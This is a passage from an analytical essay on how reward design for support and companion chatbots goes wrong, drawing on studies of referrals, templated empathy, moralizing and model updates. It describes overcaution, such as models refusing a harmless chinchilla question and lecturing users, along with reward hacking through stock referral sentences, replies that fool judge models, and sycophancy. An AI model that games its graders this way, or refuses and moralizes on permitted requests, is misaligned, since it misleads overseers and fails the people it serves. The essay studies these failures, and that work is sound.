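Do and colleagues also compared disruptive changes, which removed or restricted a way of relating to the companion, with milder ones, which altered only its quality or convenience. A rule that blocks affectionate conversation counts as disruptive even if the app still works, but a duller personality alone usually doesn't. Relative to each community's earlier level, the odds of suicidal language were about 46% higher after disruptive changes than after milder ones. A sudden ban on closeness may therefore be riskier than a modest cooling of tone.

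These studies measure language in online communities, not diagnoses. Do and colleagues chose most of their events partly because users had complained about them, so their study probably makes updates look more upsetting than they usually are.

### GPT-5 and the end of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, the chatbot's manner changed and most users also lost access to GPT-4o. One Reddit user quoted by the Australian broadcaster SBS had been used to getting an upbeat paragraph and now got a single sentence. "I literally lost my only friend overnight with no warning," the user wrote.

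OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reported that GPT-5 had improved at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance and at reducing sycophancy. Training against reliance may have made the model cold, and the timing is consistent with that, but GPT-5 also differed from earlier models in many other ways, and people who had enjoyed flattery might describe an honest reply as cold. The public record doesn't show which part of the training changed the model's manner.

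OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back as an option and later scheduled its final shutdown for 13 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal*, the company said it had built the older model's warmth into its newer ones. That suggests OpenAI saw the loss of warmth as a defect.

### Whether the complaints came from the most dependent users

Perhaps the people who complained were the ones who most needed to use the chatbot less. People who quit smoking are irritable for a while, but that isn't a reason to keep smoking. If so, an outcry after an update might even be a sign that the update was working.

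The numbers are consistent with this explanation. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, which the technology newsletter Platformer calculated was about 1.2 million people. A tiny fraction of them could fill a forum with complaints. Semafor interviewed a woman who considers herself married to her chatbot and is working with a therapist to cut her use from 15 hours a day to eight. De Freitas told Boles that Reddit users may have fewer offline friends than average, but he doesn't know how much this explains and suspects that the design of the apps also contributes.

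But attachment was only part of the protest. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University studied 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. According to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*, about 27% of the posts showed emotional attachment, and users protested mainly because OpenAI had switched models without giving them a choice. Many people may simply have wanted to keep a tool that suited them.

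Complaints from dependent users still matter, because the most dependent users are the people a reliance penalty is supposed to help. Taking away someone's only company doesn't give them any other. The woman in the Semafor interview is cutting down gradually, with a therapist and with friends and family who know about the chatbot. An overnight update is sudden and doesn't come with that support. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) found that users who lost companions to updates or safety interventions got no closure and reported grief comparable to losing a person.

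So the complaints are weak evidence that a colder chatbot harms the average user, and no evidence that it helps dependent users. To test both effects, researchers would have to measure people's dependence, randomly assign them to a sudden shift to a colder chatbot, a gradual shift or no shift, and follow up months later.

### Rewarding lower use only when the need is met

A developer can repair the original reward by paying for reduced use only when the user got what they came for. OpenAI describes this as something it cares about more than time spent, though it doesn't say how it measures it. With $M = 1$ for a need that was met and $M = 0$ otherwise, the reward becomes

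$$r = M \cdot \frac{100 - u}{100}$$

A perfect measure of $M$ would give the curt chatbot nothing, but real measures make mistakes. Suppose a judge model classifies the divorced man's conversations and correctly labels the helpful version's success 90% of the time. That version then earns 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36 on average. The curt version earns 0.8 whenever the judge wrongly labels its failure a success, so it earns more on average if that happens more than 45% of the time.

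The developer can make this harder by using a hinge like the one in the stoic reward, so that reductions beyond 40 minutes add nothing to the reward. The curt version then has to get past the judge more than 90% of the time.

| Reward | Helpful version | Curt version | Curt version wins if the judge is fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any fall in use | 0.40 | 0.80 | Always wins |
| Only if the need was met | 0.36 | 0.80 × error rate | Over 45% of the time |
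| Same, capped at 40 minutes | 0.36 | 0.40 × error rate | Over 90% of the time |

The right cap differs from person to person, and the developer knows it here only because the example is invented. Training will also raise the judge's error rate. A chatbot that ends with "Glad we got that sorted!" will often get a polite "thanks" from someone who has given up, and the transcript will look like a success. Button clicks can also mislead. OpenAI's reminder during long sessions offers the choices "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", so an irritated user who wants to stop may press "This was helpful". A developer who counted those clicks as met needs could end up rewarding conversations that didn't help.

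A chatbot could also score well by treating a user's need as smaller than it is. Suppose someone asks how to cancel a restaurant booking because a friend has let her down again. The chatbot explains the cancellation policy, says nothing about the friend, and ends the conversation. A judge who looks only at the stated request marks it as met. Asking users at the start what they want would help, but the chatbot could steer them toward small requests that it can finish quickly. If the developer treats silence as success, it will also count users who left disappointed as having had their problems solved.

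Meeting some needs shouldn't reduce use. A widower who likes to talk about his wife on Sunday evenings may get what he wants every week, but under a reward for reduced use, his steady use would count as a failure. One solution is to let users choose their own limits and to reward lower use only for those who asked for it. But a chatbot trained that way would be rewarded for persuading people to set limits they would have kept anyway.

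## Stock advice to see a therapist, call a friend or take a break

A developer who distrusts usage logs can grade the chatbot's replies instead. Suggesting outside help is an obvious behavior to reward, because it discourages exclusive attachment to the chatbot and a judge model can easily detect it. But the chatbot can then earn the reward by adding the same sentence to every conversation, whether or not the advice fits.

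### How a fixed sentence wins

Suppose a nurse writes that she has been snapping at her children all week, since her shifts changed. A judge model grades the chatbot's reply on four items, and the reward is the share of the available weight that the reply earns. One reply is "That sounds hard. It might help to take a break, call a friend or see a therapist." Another is "That sounds hard. What time do you get home now, and who has the kids until then?"

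| Rubric item | Weight | Stock referral | Question about her shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the feeling | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Suggests outside help | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Offers a way of coping | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Asks about the situation | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | | 7/8 = 0.88 | 3/8 = 0.38 |

The question is probably more useful to her, but the stock referral earns more than twice the reward. If the developer triples the weight for asking, the referral still scores higher, at 0.7 to 0.5. With an even higher weight the question scores higher, but a reply that contains both always gets the maximum reward. The chatbot then learns to add the stock sentence to every reply, perhaps followed by a stock question.

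The sentence would earn the same 5 points whether the user was a student who had failed an exam or a man whose dog had died. A friend who suggests a therapist has usually noticed something worrying, so a friend's suggestion tends to come with attention to the person. Training can lead a chatbot to make the suggestion without that attention, which makes this a causal Goodhart failure.

Penalising length would barely discourage stock advice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) warns that longer answers have more chances to satisfy a rubric's positive items, and OpenAI now corrects its reported health scores for length. On HealthBench, the correction is about 3 points out of 100 for every 500 characters. The referral sentence to the nurse has 64 characters, so including it would lower the answer's score by about 0.4 points.

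The developer could instead give credit for a referral only when the situation calls for one, and for leaving it out otherwise. Suppose 10 of every 100 conversations call for a referral. A chatbot that always refers gets credit 10 times and one that never refers gets credit 90 times, so never referring now scores higher. Always referring scores higher only if each needed referral counts for more than nine times as much as each needless one avoided. A chatbot that can tell the cases apart outscores both, but telling them apart is much harder to learn.

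### How often chatbots recommend professionals

In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), Flathers, Noorily and colleagues gave 41 language models 19 short descriptions of mental health cases. They worded each case as a clinician, a relative or the person concerned might, added one of five questions, and collected 35,055 replies. A judge model marked whether each reply advised consulting a professional.

The models advised consulting a professional in 95% of replies to relatives and to the people themselves, compared with 66% of replies to clinicians. Most of the cases described conditions such as depression or an eating disorder, for which this is good advice. But one was a control case of ordinary stress that fell short of any disorder, and 64.3% of replies about it still advised consulting a professional. When the models were simply asked what they would recommend for that case, 53.1% of replies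 did so. Yet when 29 of the models rated lists of treatments for the same case, "no intervention" came first or tied for first in 93% of the ratings.

Both results can be true, because a reply can recommend no treatment and still suggest seeing someone if the stress continues. The judge also flagged more replies than human coders did in a validation sample (85% versus 74%), and adjusting for that would lower the 53% to roughly 46%. But the stress figures include replies to clinicians, who generally got this advice less often, so the rate for ordinary users is probably higher.

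The models adjusted their advice somewhat to the case. On the open question, 91.3% of replies about depression advised consulting a professional, 1.7 times the rate for stress. A user who gets this advice therefore learns only a little about how serious their problem looks. The overall rate also varied between models given identical cases, from 62% for Mistral Small 4 to 98% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. This difference must come from how developers built the models, but the audit can't show whether a reward for referrals contributed to it.

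Advice that named a product could be just as generic. When asked about apps, the models recommended the meditation app Headspace in 84% of replies about stress and its competitor Calm in 84% of replies about a recent bereavement. When asked the open question, they recommended Headspace in 6.5% of replies about stress and Calm in 1.1% of replies about bereavement.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that this model, which used fewer caveats than its predecessor, did 10.1% worse at seeking context before referral. In another version of the card, OpenAI describes the problem as poorer emergency triage. The model did 4.4% better at asking for important missing information in general. Its total score on this part of HealthBench fell by only half a point, so a developer watching the total could easily have missed the decline.

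The card doesn't show whether the model referred people too soon or questioned people who needed immediate care, and it doesn't identify a cause in training. OpenAI later reported that physicians found GPT-5.5 Instant missed fewer warning signs and referrals than older models, but this doesn't show whether the newer model asks enough questions before referring people.

### One template for most troubles

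Referrals often arrive in replies with a standard shape. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, divided supportive replies into ten kinds of move, such as validating a feeling, giving advice or asking a question. They then searched for a sequence of moves that fitted as many model replies as possible. The one they found begins like this:

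`X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+`

The reply may open with sympathy (X). It then paraphrases (P) or validates (V) what the person said, may add more sympathy or encouragement (E), and moves on to advice (A), information (I) and further paraphrase. A question mark means a step is optional, and a plus sign means it can be repeated. Longer replies add more rounds of reassurance and advice.

On 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support, the full template fitted 83–90% of replies from three models, but only 40% of replies by paid writers with a background in psychology. On 1,000 other posts, it fitted 60–83% of replies from three newer models and 6% of top-rated Reddit comments. Part of this second gap arises because people shared their own experiences in 68% of the Reddit comments. The template doesn't include such experiences, and a chatbot can't honestly claim to have them.

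One sample reply advised someone whose rage over a video game had led to self-harm to take regular breaks, talk to someone they trusted and, if the anger became too much, see a therapist. Each suggestion was sensible, but the reply contained no questions. In the first set of posts, only 1–11% of each model's replies contained one.

In the first study, readers gave the models' replies average empathy ratings of 4.1 to 4.2, compared with 3.7 for the human writers' replies. But a rater who judges one reply at a time can't tell that thousands of other people received much the same one, so training on such ratings doesn't penalize templates.

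The template describes only the order of moves, so its advice step could as easily hold a carefully chosen suggestion as a stock one. Gueorguieva and colleagues also tested models that are now old. Neither their study nor the audit shows what caused the pattern. Models might have copied it from human helpers, learned it from raters' preferences or picked it up from safety training. Some RLVER models settled on stock lines while training on an emotion score, which makes a reward a plausible cause but doesn't establish that it was the cause in commercial chatbots.

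### An attempt to train variety

Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) did run training experiments in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*. Using the same ten moves, they measured how often a move in one reply reappeared in the next. The rate was 0.50–0.56 for three older chatbots and 0.27 for human supporters. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a reward only for good counselling, its rate rose from 0.57 to 0.67.

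That rise probably reflects longer replies. The average reply grew from 75 to 205 words, and the number of kinds of move it contained rose from 4.7 to 6.6. A model that chose 6.6 of the ten moves at random would repeat a given move 66% of the time. The reward evidently favoured replies that did more things at once, as a rubric with many positive items can. But it also taught the model to encourage people to say more, so the experiment doesn't show that rewards for quality lead to stock referrals.

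To reduce repetition, Zhan and colleagues added a bonus for moves that differed from those in the previous reply:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q_t \,\|\, P_{t-1}) = \sum_k Q_t(k)\log\frac{Q_t(k)}{P_{t-1}(k)}$$

Here $Q_t(k)$ is the share of move $k$ in the current reply and $P_{t-1}(k)$ is its share in the previous one, with a small amount added to every count to avoid division by zero. If the previous reply was two sentences of advice, two more sentences of advice would earn a bonus of 0, and two questions would earn about 2.

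With this bonus, the larger model's repetition rate fell to 0.42. Its replies had about as many kinds of moves as before training, so it was varying them more. A 1.7-billion-parameter model's rate stayed at 0.51. Rewarding a wide mix of moves within each reply raised repetition to 0.86 in both models and lowered the larger one's empathy score below its starting level.

A chatbot could still give stock referrals after this fix. The bonus compares each reply only with the one before it, so the chatbot could recommend a therapist on every second turn. It could also give every user the same varied sequence, because the bonus never compares conversations with each other. Zhan and colleagues tested single replies to fixed transcripts, so they don't know whether the variety would last in a live conversation.

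### When the user says no

Stock advice leaves the chatbot with little to add if the person declines it. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. In each, a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down referrals up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

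The chatbots' first reply recommended outside help in 99.7% of conversations, almost always with a specific resource such as a crisis line. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending it after the user's first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it through an average of 9.94 out of 10 refusals.

After the change of subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash returned to its referral in 99.3% of conversations but asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies. The four Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply after a refusal but rarely recommended outside help. Only 2.0% of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help after a refusal included a question about what was keeping the person from seeking it. Suicide-prevention courses for laypeople teach them to ask this, because people who refuse help often have a reason that somebody could address.

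Giving up quickly isn't clearly better, because chatbots that stopped referring users elsewhere sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's support (correlation −0.80). In all five product lines that Nepal and colleagues tested in two versions, the newer version persisted less, and they couldn't determine why. Their simulated user always refused with the same scripted words, so the study can't show which approach would get a real person to accept help.

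People's reactions to such advice depend partly on what care they can reach. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 people and interviewed six chatbot users and ten mental health professionals about occasions when a chatbot declines to engage. One user, who lives ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later decided it had been right. A woman with a disability distrusted the crisis line because a call might bring the police, and she found suggestions to take a walk outside distressing. Another user was told to see a doctor after remarking that one drink now made him tired, and he found such advice infantilizing.

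The six interviews show that the same advice can help one person and be useless to another. A rubric item for "suggests outside help" doesn't capture that difference, though six interviews can't show how common each reaction is. The professionals generally defended referral as the safer default, since nobody can predict how a distressed person will take a chatbot's advice. One acknowledged that a bare crisis number can feel like the AI hanging up, and suggested asking which of two crisis services the person would rather use.

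### When a needless referral is worth making

The professionals have a strong argument, because a missed crisis can cost a life and a needless referral usually costs a moment's irritation. Let $p$ be the probability that a user is in crisis, $L$ the harm if they get no help, $f$ the chance that a referral brings help they would otherwise have gone without, and $c$ the cost of a needless referral. A referral is worth making when its expected benefit, $pfL$, exceeds its expected cost, $(1-p)c$, which means when

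$$p > \frac{c}{c + fL}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a needless referral does 1 unit of harm, an unaided crisis does 10,000, and one referral in ten works. A referral is then worthwhile if the chance that the person is in crisis is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Near that threshold, roughly 999 of every 1,000 referrals go to people who don't need them, and referring people is still right. A high rate of needless referrals therefore doesn't prove that a chatbot refers too often. Someone who talks about wanting to die is far above the threshold, while the nurse with the new shifts may well be below it.

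But this treats every referral as a separate event, and people who see the same sentence in every conversation may stop paying attention to it. Say 100 of 10,000 users are in crisis. One chatbot refers everybody, and another refers 1,000 users, including 90 of the 100. If a tenth of the people in crisis who are referred act on it, 10 get help through the first chatbot and 9 through the second. The first chatbot makes 8,990 more needless referrals to reach one more person, which is only just worth it if an unaided crisis is as bad as 10,000 needless referrals.

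Suppose constant repetition lowers the share who act from 10% to 8%. The chatbot that refers everybody then gets help to only 8 people, so it does worse than the selective one even if needless referrals do no harm. The break-even point is 9%, because the selective chatbot finds 90% of the crises and 10% of the people it refers act. If it found only half of the crises, referring everybody would reach more people as long as the share who act stayed above 5%. Blanket referral therefore makes most sense for a chatbot that is bad at recognising crises.

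None of these studies measured how quickly people start to ignore a chatbot's referrals. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees described learning to recognise boilerplate in a chatbot's gentler refusals, so people could plausibly tire of referrals too. If someone is in acute danger, repeating a referral even a tenth time might be worth the irritation. But asking why the person won't call may well do more good than giving the number again.

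### Anthropic's case against an unconditional rule

A rule to refer everyone to a professional might also affect how a model behaves in other conversations. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) use the rule "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics" as a cautionary example in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. They argue that if Anthropic trained Claude to follow this rule even when it didn't serve the person, Claude might come to see itself as an entity that cares more about covering itself than about meeting people's needs. A model with that trait might hedge just as defensively when asked about a medicine or a legal deadline.

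Their argument is based on Anthropic's view that training a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on a model. They don't cite an experiment on referrals, so their conclusion is a reasonable prediction that still needs testing. They also accept that firm rules make sense when mistakes are severe enough, which plainly includes suicide risk, so their objection leaves room for a fixed rule in a crisis.

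The example could influence training directly, because Anthropic has Claude use the constitution to write training conversations and rank possible replies. Anthropic also rewards appropriate answers in sensitive conversations, and defines "appropriate" using both people's preferences and its own idea of Claude's character. Both methods depend on recognising when a referral is suitable, and a chatbot can learn to make an unsuitable one look suitable. For example, "With your new shifts, it might help to see a therapist" mentions the nurse's circumstances without taking them into account.

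Flathers and colleagues' audit shows no sign that Claude has referred people to professionals less often since the constitution appeared. Claude Opus 4.5, which predates it, advised relatives and patients to consult a professional in about 86% of replies, and the later Claude Fable 5 did so in about 98%. Most of the cases called for professional help, so the higher rate may be an improvement.

### Laws that require or count referrals

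Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. The law, SB 243, also requires operators to report on their use of the referral protocol. Tang and colleagues worry that such rules encourage standard replies that are easy to defend legally but insensitive to the person's situation.

The duty to refer is easy to justify because it applies to people whose risk is far above any sensible threshold. But the law doesn't specify what a chatbot should do after a refusal, and the 17 chatbots in Nepal and colleagues' study differed most at that point. Developers may have concentrated on the behaviour that regulators and safety tests check, or ordinary caution may have led them to similar first replies. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

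A published count of referrals would be as ambiguous a target as minutes of use. A rise could mean that more users are in crisis, that the chatbot has become better at noticing them, or that it now refers people who are merely tired. The company would have a reason to refer too many people if a high count looked responsible, or to notice fewer crises if it looked alarming. Regulators would learn more from how many crises the chatbot missed and how many people reached help, though both are much harder to measure.

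Laws that require break reminders need not distort training. If a timer in the app displays the reminder, the model never has to learn to produce it, and the main risk is that users get into the habit of dismissing it. Training could be distorted if a developer added "suggests a break" to a training rubric to demonstrate compliance, because the chatbot could then be rewarded for suggesting a break two minutes into a conversation. Similarly, New York's law on AI companions would not distort training if the app displayed a notice on its own, but it could if the company trained the model to raise a score.

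## Moralizing and unasked-for reassurance

A chatbot can look caring without referring the user to outside help. It can open with a warning, tell the user to take a breath, guess that they are anxious, or assure them that nothing is wrong with them. Some people in distress want this, but someone asking about coffee probably doesn't. A reward that penalises only unsafe replies does not discourage such comments when they are unwanted.

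### A penalty on one side only

Suppose a student asks how late she can drink coffee and still sleep before an exam. A judge model checks each reply against a safety policy and deducts a point for a violation. It flags 2% of plain answers, but only 1% of answers that begin "It's normal to feel anxious. Take a breath." The gain is tiny, but the opening carries no penalty, so training favours adding it. Training also favours guessing at her feelings, because the judge may reward the guess if she is anxious and doesn't penalize it if she isn't.

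The developer could charge for needless concern. Let $V = 1$ for a violation and $N = 1$ for a soothing opening that the user didn't need:

$$r = -V - kN$$

The opening then pays only if

$$\Delta > k(1-p)$$

where $\Delta$ is the amount by which it lowers the chance of a violation and $p$ is the chance that the user needs it. For the student, let $\Delta$ be 0.01 and $p$ be 0.05, so any $k$ above about 0.011 removes the opening. Another user writes that he hasn't slept for a week and sees no point in going on. If the opening lowers the chance of a violation by 0.10 and he needs it with 95% probability, only a $k$ above 2 would remove it. The developer therefore has a wide range of penalties that suit both users.

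The judge also has to detect needless concern, and the training conversations have to include everyday questions, such as ones about coffee. If every user in the training data is in serious trouble, $N$ is almost always zero and the size of $k$ hardly matters. The chatbot may then keep soothing users in ordinary conversations, which the reward never covered.

### A lecture about chinchillas

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with reward models trained on people's preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. In one extreme example, a user thinking of getting a chinchilla asked for information. Before reward training, the model described the animal's fur, habits and diet, though it repeated itself. After training with a standard reward model, it refused to answer, cited its ethical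 principles, urged the user to be kind, and recommended seeking support.

When asked whether Japanese and Korean cars are more valuable than other imports, the chatbot gave much the same lecture, followed by a long, repetitive passage about looking after one's mental health. When a user asked how to put out food for wild deer, the reply turned to self-harm and substance use.

Miao and colleagues count excessive caution as reward hacking. They had GPT-4 flag replies that refused harmless questions out of excessive concern about safety, repeated themselves, or went off topic. In the reward model they designed, the flagged replies were far from what the language model typically wrote before reward training, as one would expect of an extremal failure.

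The standard reward model had also learned from comparisons of helpfulness, and about half the training prompts called for a helpful answer, so it was not a purely one-sided penalty. It probably learned that refusals and expressions of concern go with good ratings on dangerous questions, then scored them highly on other questions too. Adding helpfulness data therefore does not guarantee that a chatbot won't moralize. But the examples are hand-picked, and the same reward with a KL penalty produced ordinary answers to all three questions.

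### Complaints about GPT-5.2 Instant

Commercial chatbots moralize more subtly. TechRadar's *ChatGPT 5.2 branded a ‘step backwards’ by disappointed early users* quotes one early user who called GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, "Too corporate, too 'safe'", but it cautions that unhappy users tend to be the loudest. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor* describes Reddit users who felt "infantilized" because the chatbot assumed they were panicking when they only wanted information, and reports that some cancelled their subscriptions.

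When OpenAI announced GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it acknowledged that GPT-5.2 Instant could sound preachy, refuse questions it could have answered safely, and make unwarranted assumptions about users' intentions or emotions. In OpenAI's example, a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2 Instant begins, "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you," though the user hadn't mentioned feeling broken. After some remarks about the city's dating scene, the model adds that none of this makes the user unlovable.

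GPT-5.3 Instant drops that opening, but it still tells the user that this isn't a personal failure and lists emotional qualities they may want in a relationship. OpenAI chose this reply to show the improvement, yet it contains a lot of unrequested reassurance.

In another of OpenAI's examples, a user wants trajectory calculations for long-distance archery. GPT-5.2 Instant first says that it can't help anyone hit a real target at long range, while GPT-5.3 Instant asks for the bow's draw weight and the arrow's speed. The older model's disclaimer was about weapons, so training for wellbeing probably doesn't explain everything that users found preachy.

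### A perfect score for an overbearing model

OpenAI also said that tone problems don't always show up in benchmarks. It had published scores for the three Instant models on simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and published new figures for the same tests two months later.

| Test | Published | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | March 2026 | 0.832 | 1.000 | 0.985 |
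| | May 2026 | 0.818 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Emotional reliance | March 2026 | 0.945 | 0.952 | 0.992 |
| | May 2026 | 0.976 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| Self-harm | March 2026 | 0.845 | 0.920 | 0.911 |
| | May 2026 | 0.842 | 0.976 | 0.924 |

Each score is the share of the chatbot's messages that violate no safety policy in long conversations with a simulated user who tries to provoke a bad reply. Telling someone that they aren't broken violates no policy, so GPT-5.2 Instant could be overbearing and still score 1.000 on mental health. This is good evidence that the test doesn't detect an overbearing manner, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI caused it by pursuing such scores.

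One difficulty is that these tests probably played no part in training GPT-5.2, because OpenAI introduced them before GPT-5.3 Instant's launch. But the company was already tracking similar behaviour with older tests. OpenAI reported at the time that an update to GPT-5 between August and October 2025 raised the mental-health score on those tests from 0.273 to 0.926. It also reported that the score rose again between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 Instant, from 0.883 to 0.995, although the reliance score fell from 0.945 to 0.938.

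OpenAI also treated this as an achievement. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) singled out self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance as areas where the GPT-5.2 models had especially improved. OpenAI's Fidji Simo made a similar point to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025).

In the October update, OpenAI taught the model to recognise distress and de-escalate conversations, which could plausibly explain the soothing phrases. A model that learned this too broadly might tell a calm person to take a breath. The older tests would probably have missed this, because OpenAI built them mainly from very long, near-worst-case conversations that already contained bad replies from earlier models, which are very different from a one-line question about dating. However, OpenAI has never named its wellbeing training as the cause, and its announcement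 of GPT-5.3 Instant gives no cause.

The reliance scores are evidence against a trade-off between safety and a bearable tone. In the March figures, GPT-5.3 Instant was less preachy than its predecessor and scored better on reliance, at 0.992 against 0.952. In the May figures, both models have perfect mental-health scores, so the overbearing predecessor no longer stands out on that measure, and the improvement in reliance shrinks to 0.003. But neither set of figures is evidence that correcting the tone made reliance worse.

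The self-harm results are more worrying. In the March figures, the share of messages that violated the policy rose from 8.0% with GPT-5.2 Instant to 8.9% with GPT-5.3 Instant. In the May figures, it rose from 2.4% to 7.6%. OpenAI acknowledged the worse result in March, but saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm when it tried the model on real users. Some of the caution that annoyed people may have been useful in the most dangerous conversations. The evidence for this is weak, because GPT-5.2 Instant's self-harm violation rate differed by 5.6 points between the two publications, more than the gap between the two models in either set of figures.

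### Therapy language in a dispute about rent

Models other than OpenAI's Instant models also give unrequested reassurance. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared the top-voted comments on 11,565 posts from a Reddit relationship-advice forum with replies to the same posts from four inexpensive models made by Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The models used therapeutic words such as "boundaries" and "healing" 4.7 to 11.0 times per 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 2.4 times in the comments.

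The models also spread these words more evenly across topics, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.39, compared with 0.99 for the commenters. When someone asked about splitting the rent with a partner who earned more, the top comment suggested dividing it in proportion to income. A model advised the writer to honour their "boundaries around financial security" while staying open to the partner's perspective.

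The models expressed concern but did not give much firmer advice when a situation was serious. In 891 posts, all four models classified the problem as harmful. Their advice on these posts scored 0.39 on a scale of how far it leaned toward leaving the relationship, while the commenters' advice scored 0.64. The models scored 0.28 on posts where none of them saw any harm, so recognising harm made only a modest difference. On the harmful cases, they also used 28 times as much therapeutic framing as the commenters. One writer's partner monitored her location and restricted her friendships. The top commenter called this abuse and told her to leave, while a model asked whether she had tried talking openly about her feelings.

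A grader who rewards visible concern could easily prefer the model's reply, even though the woman may need the forum's reply more. But the forum is not a reliable standard of good advice. van Nuenen chose it because its voters favour blunt verdicts, which makes differences easy to measure, and a commenter who says "leave" doesn't have to know whether the writer can afford to. The study also can't isolate why the replies differ. Safety training, the mixture of styles in the training data and the general design of these assistants are all plausible contributors.

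### If complaints become the reward

A developer could try to stop moralizing by training on user complaints, but people also complain about criticism they deserve. Suppose a man asks whether he was wrong to skip his brother's wedding for a football match. If the chatbot says yes, he may call it preachy, just as a student might when it needlessly tells her to breathe. If 5% of needless lectures and 4% of fair criticisms draw a complaint, a reward for fewer complaints discourages both almost equally. The chatbot can earn most of that reward by never telling anyone they are wrong.

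Models already tend to soften or withhold negative judgments when replying to the person being judged. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found this by comparing seven models' independent judgments of a person's conduct or opinion with what they wrote to that person. Training models to reduce complaints would strengthen this tendency and could bring back the flattery that made OpenAI withdraw its GPT-4o update in April 2025.

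OpenAI responds to complaints, for example by bringing back GPT-4o. It has said that GPT-5.3 Instant directly reflects user feedback, but it hasn't said whether it used complaints as a training reward.

Individual complaints can be hard to interpret. In *Please don’t retire GPT-5.1 Thinking*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user objects that GPT-5.3 Instant sounds friendly but keeps correcting points the user had already qualified. The model may have read carelessly, or it may have had a fair objection, and both would look the same in a count of complaints. Another forum post, *5.5 Instant made me leave ChatGPT*, describes the later GPT-5.5 Instant as patronizing, full of disclaimers and forced kindness. By then, OpenAI had reported a reliance score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5 Instant, lower than GPT-5.3 Instant's, although the difference was not statistically significant. A single post can't establish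 a trend, but a chatbot's caution can annoy someone whether its safety scores are rising or falling.

A better approach is to train the tone and the verdict separately. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) suggests how. It started with replies, some by humans and some by language models, telling people that they had behaved badly. Models then rewrote these replies in more receptive language without changing the verdict. Participants compared the two versions and answered questions such as which commenter they would rather approach about a personal problem of their own. The study reports that people value receptiveness. A developer could reward the more receptive of two replies only when both reach the same verdict, so that the chatbot gains nothing by changing its verdict. However, the participants were judging replies to somebody else, and the man who skipped the wedding might dislike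 either version.

### When unwanted guidance backfires

Irritating advice can still be good for people, so the complaints alone don't show that GPT-5.2 Instant did any harm. Research on reactance helps identify the cases where it might. Reactance, a term the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in the 1960s, is the urge to recover a freedom that somebody seems to be taking away. People may argue with the message, dismiss its sender, or do what it warned against. The reaction tends to be stronger when the freedom matters to them and when the message sounds like an order. Reminding people that the choice is theirs tends to weaken it.

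On this account, the same advice could help one user and backfire with another. A gambler who asks for the odds on a match and gets a lecture about addiction may place the bet partly to show that nobody tells him what to do. If he asks whether he should stop, he has invited guidance, and a frank answer is much less of a threat to his independence. The wording also matters. "Stop. Take a breath," a phrase that OpenAI has said it is cutting back on, is a command, while "The odds are 4 to 1, and you told me you wanted to stay under £20 this week" answers his question and leaves the decision to him.

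Reactance doesn't explain every complaint. When the chatbot tells the student who asked about coffee that anxiety is normal, it doesn't threaten any freedom she values. She is more likely to feel misread, or to resent having to scroll past the reassurance to find the answer. A shorter opening might fix the scrolling, but only a better judgment of her state of mind would keep her from feeling misread.

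These are predictions from research on how people respond to persuasion, and nobody has tested them on the phrases that GPT-5.2 Instant used. A developer could do so by randomly including or omitting a soothing opening for both calm and distressed users, then tracking their mood, their behaviour, and whether they keep telling the chatbot about their problems. A user who gets a lecture each time she mentions a bad night may stop mentioning them. Her transcripts would then contain less distress, which would raise any wellbeing score based on them but make the chatbot less likely to detect when she became seriously unwell.

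## People the average leaves out

Developers usually judge a chatbot by its average wellbeing score across all users. Even if everybody answers honestly, that average can rise while a minority becomes much worse off. A score that is accurate for most people can also rise for some as their wellbeing falls.

### A better mean and a harmed minority

Suppose version A of a chatbot raises wellbeing by 1 point for 95% of its users and lowers it by 10 points for the other 5%, while version B raises everybody's by 0.4. The mean for A is

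$$0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (-10) = 0.45$$

Training on the mean therefore favours A, even though A would leave 50,000 of every million users far worse off. Similarly, Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to harm the 2% of users who were susceptible.

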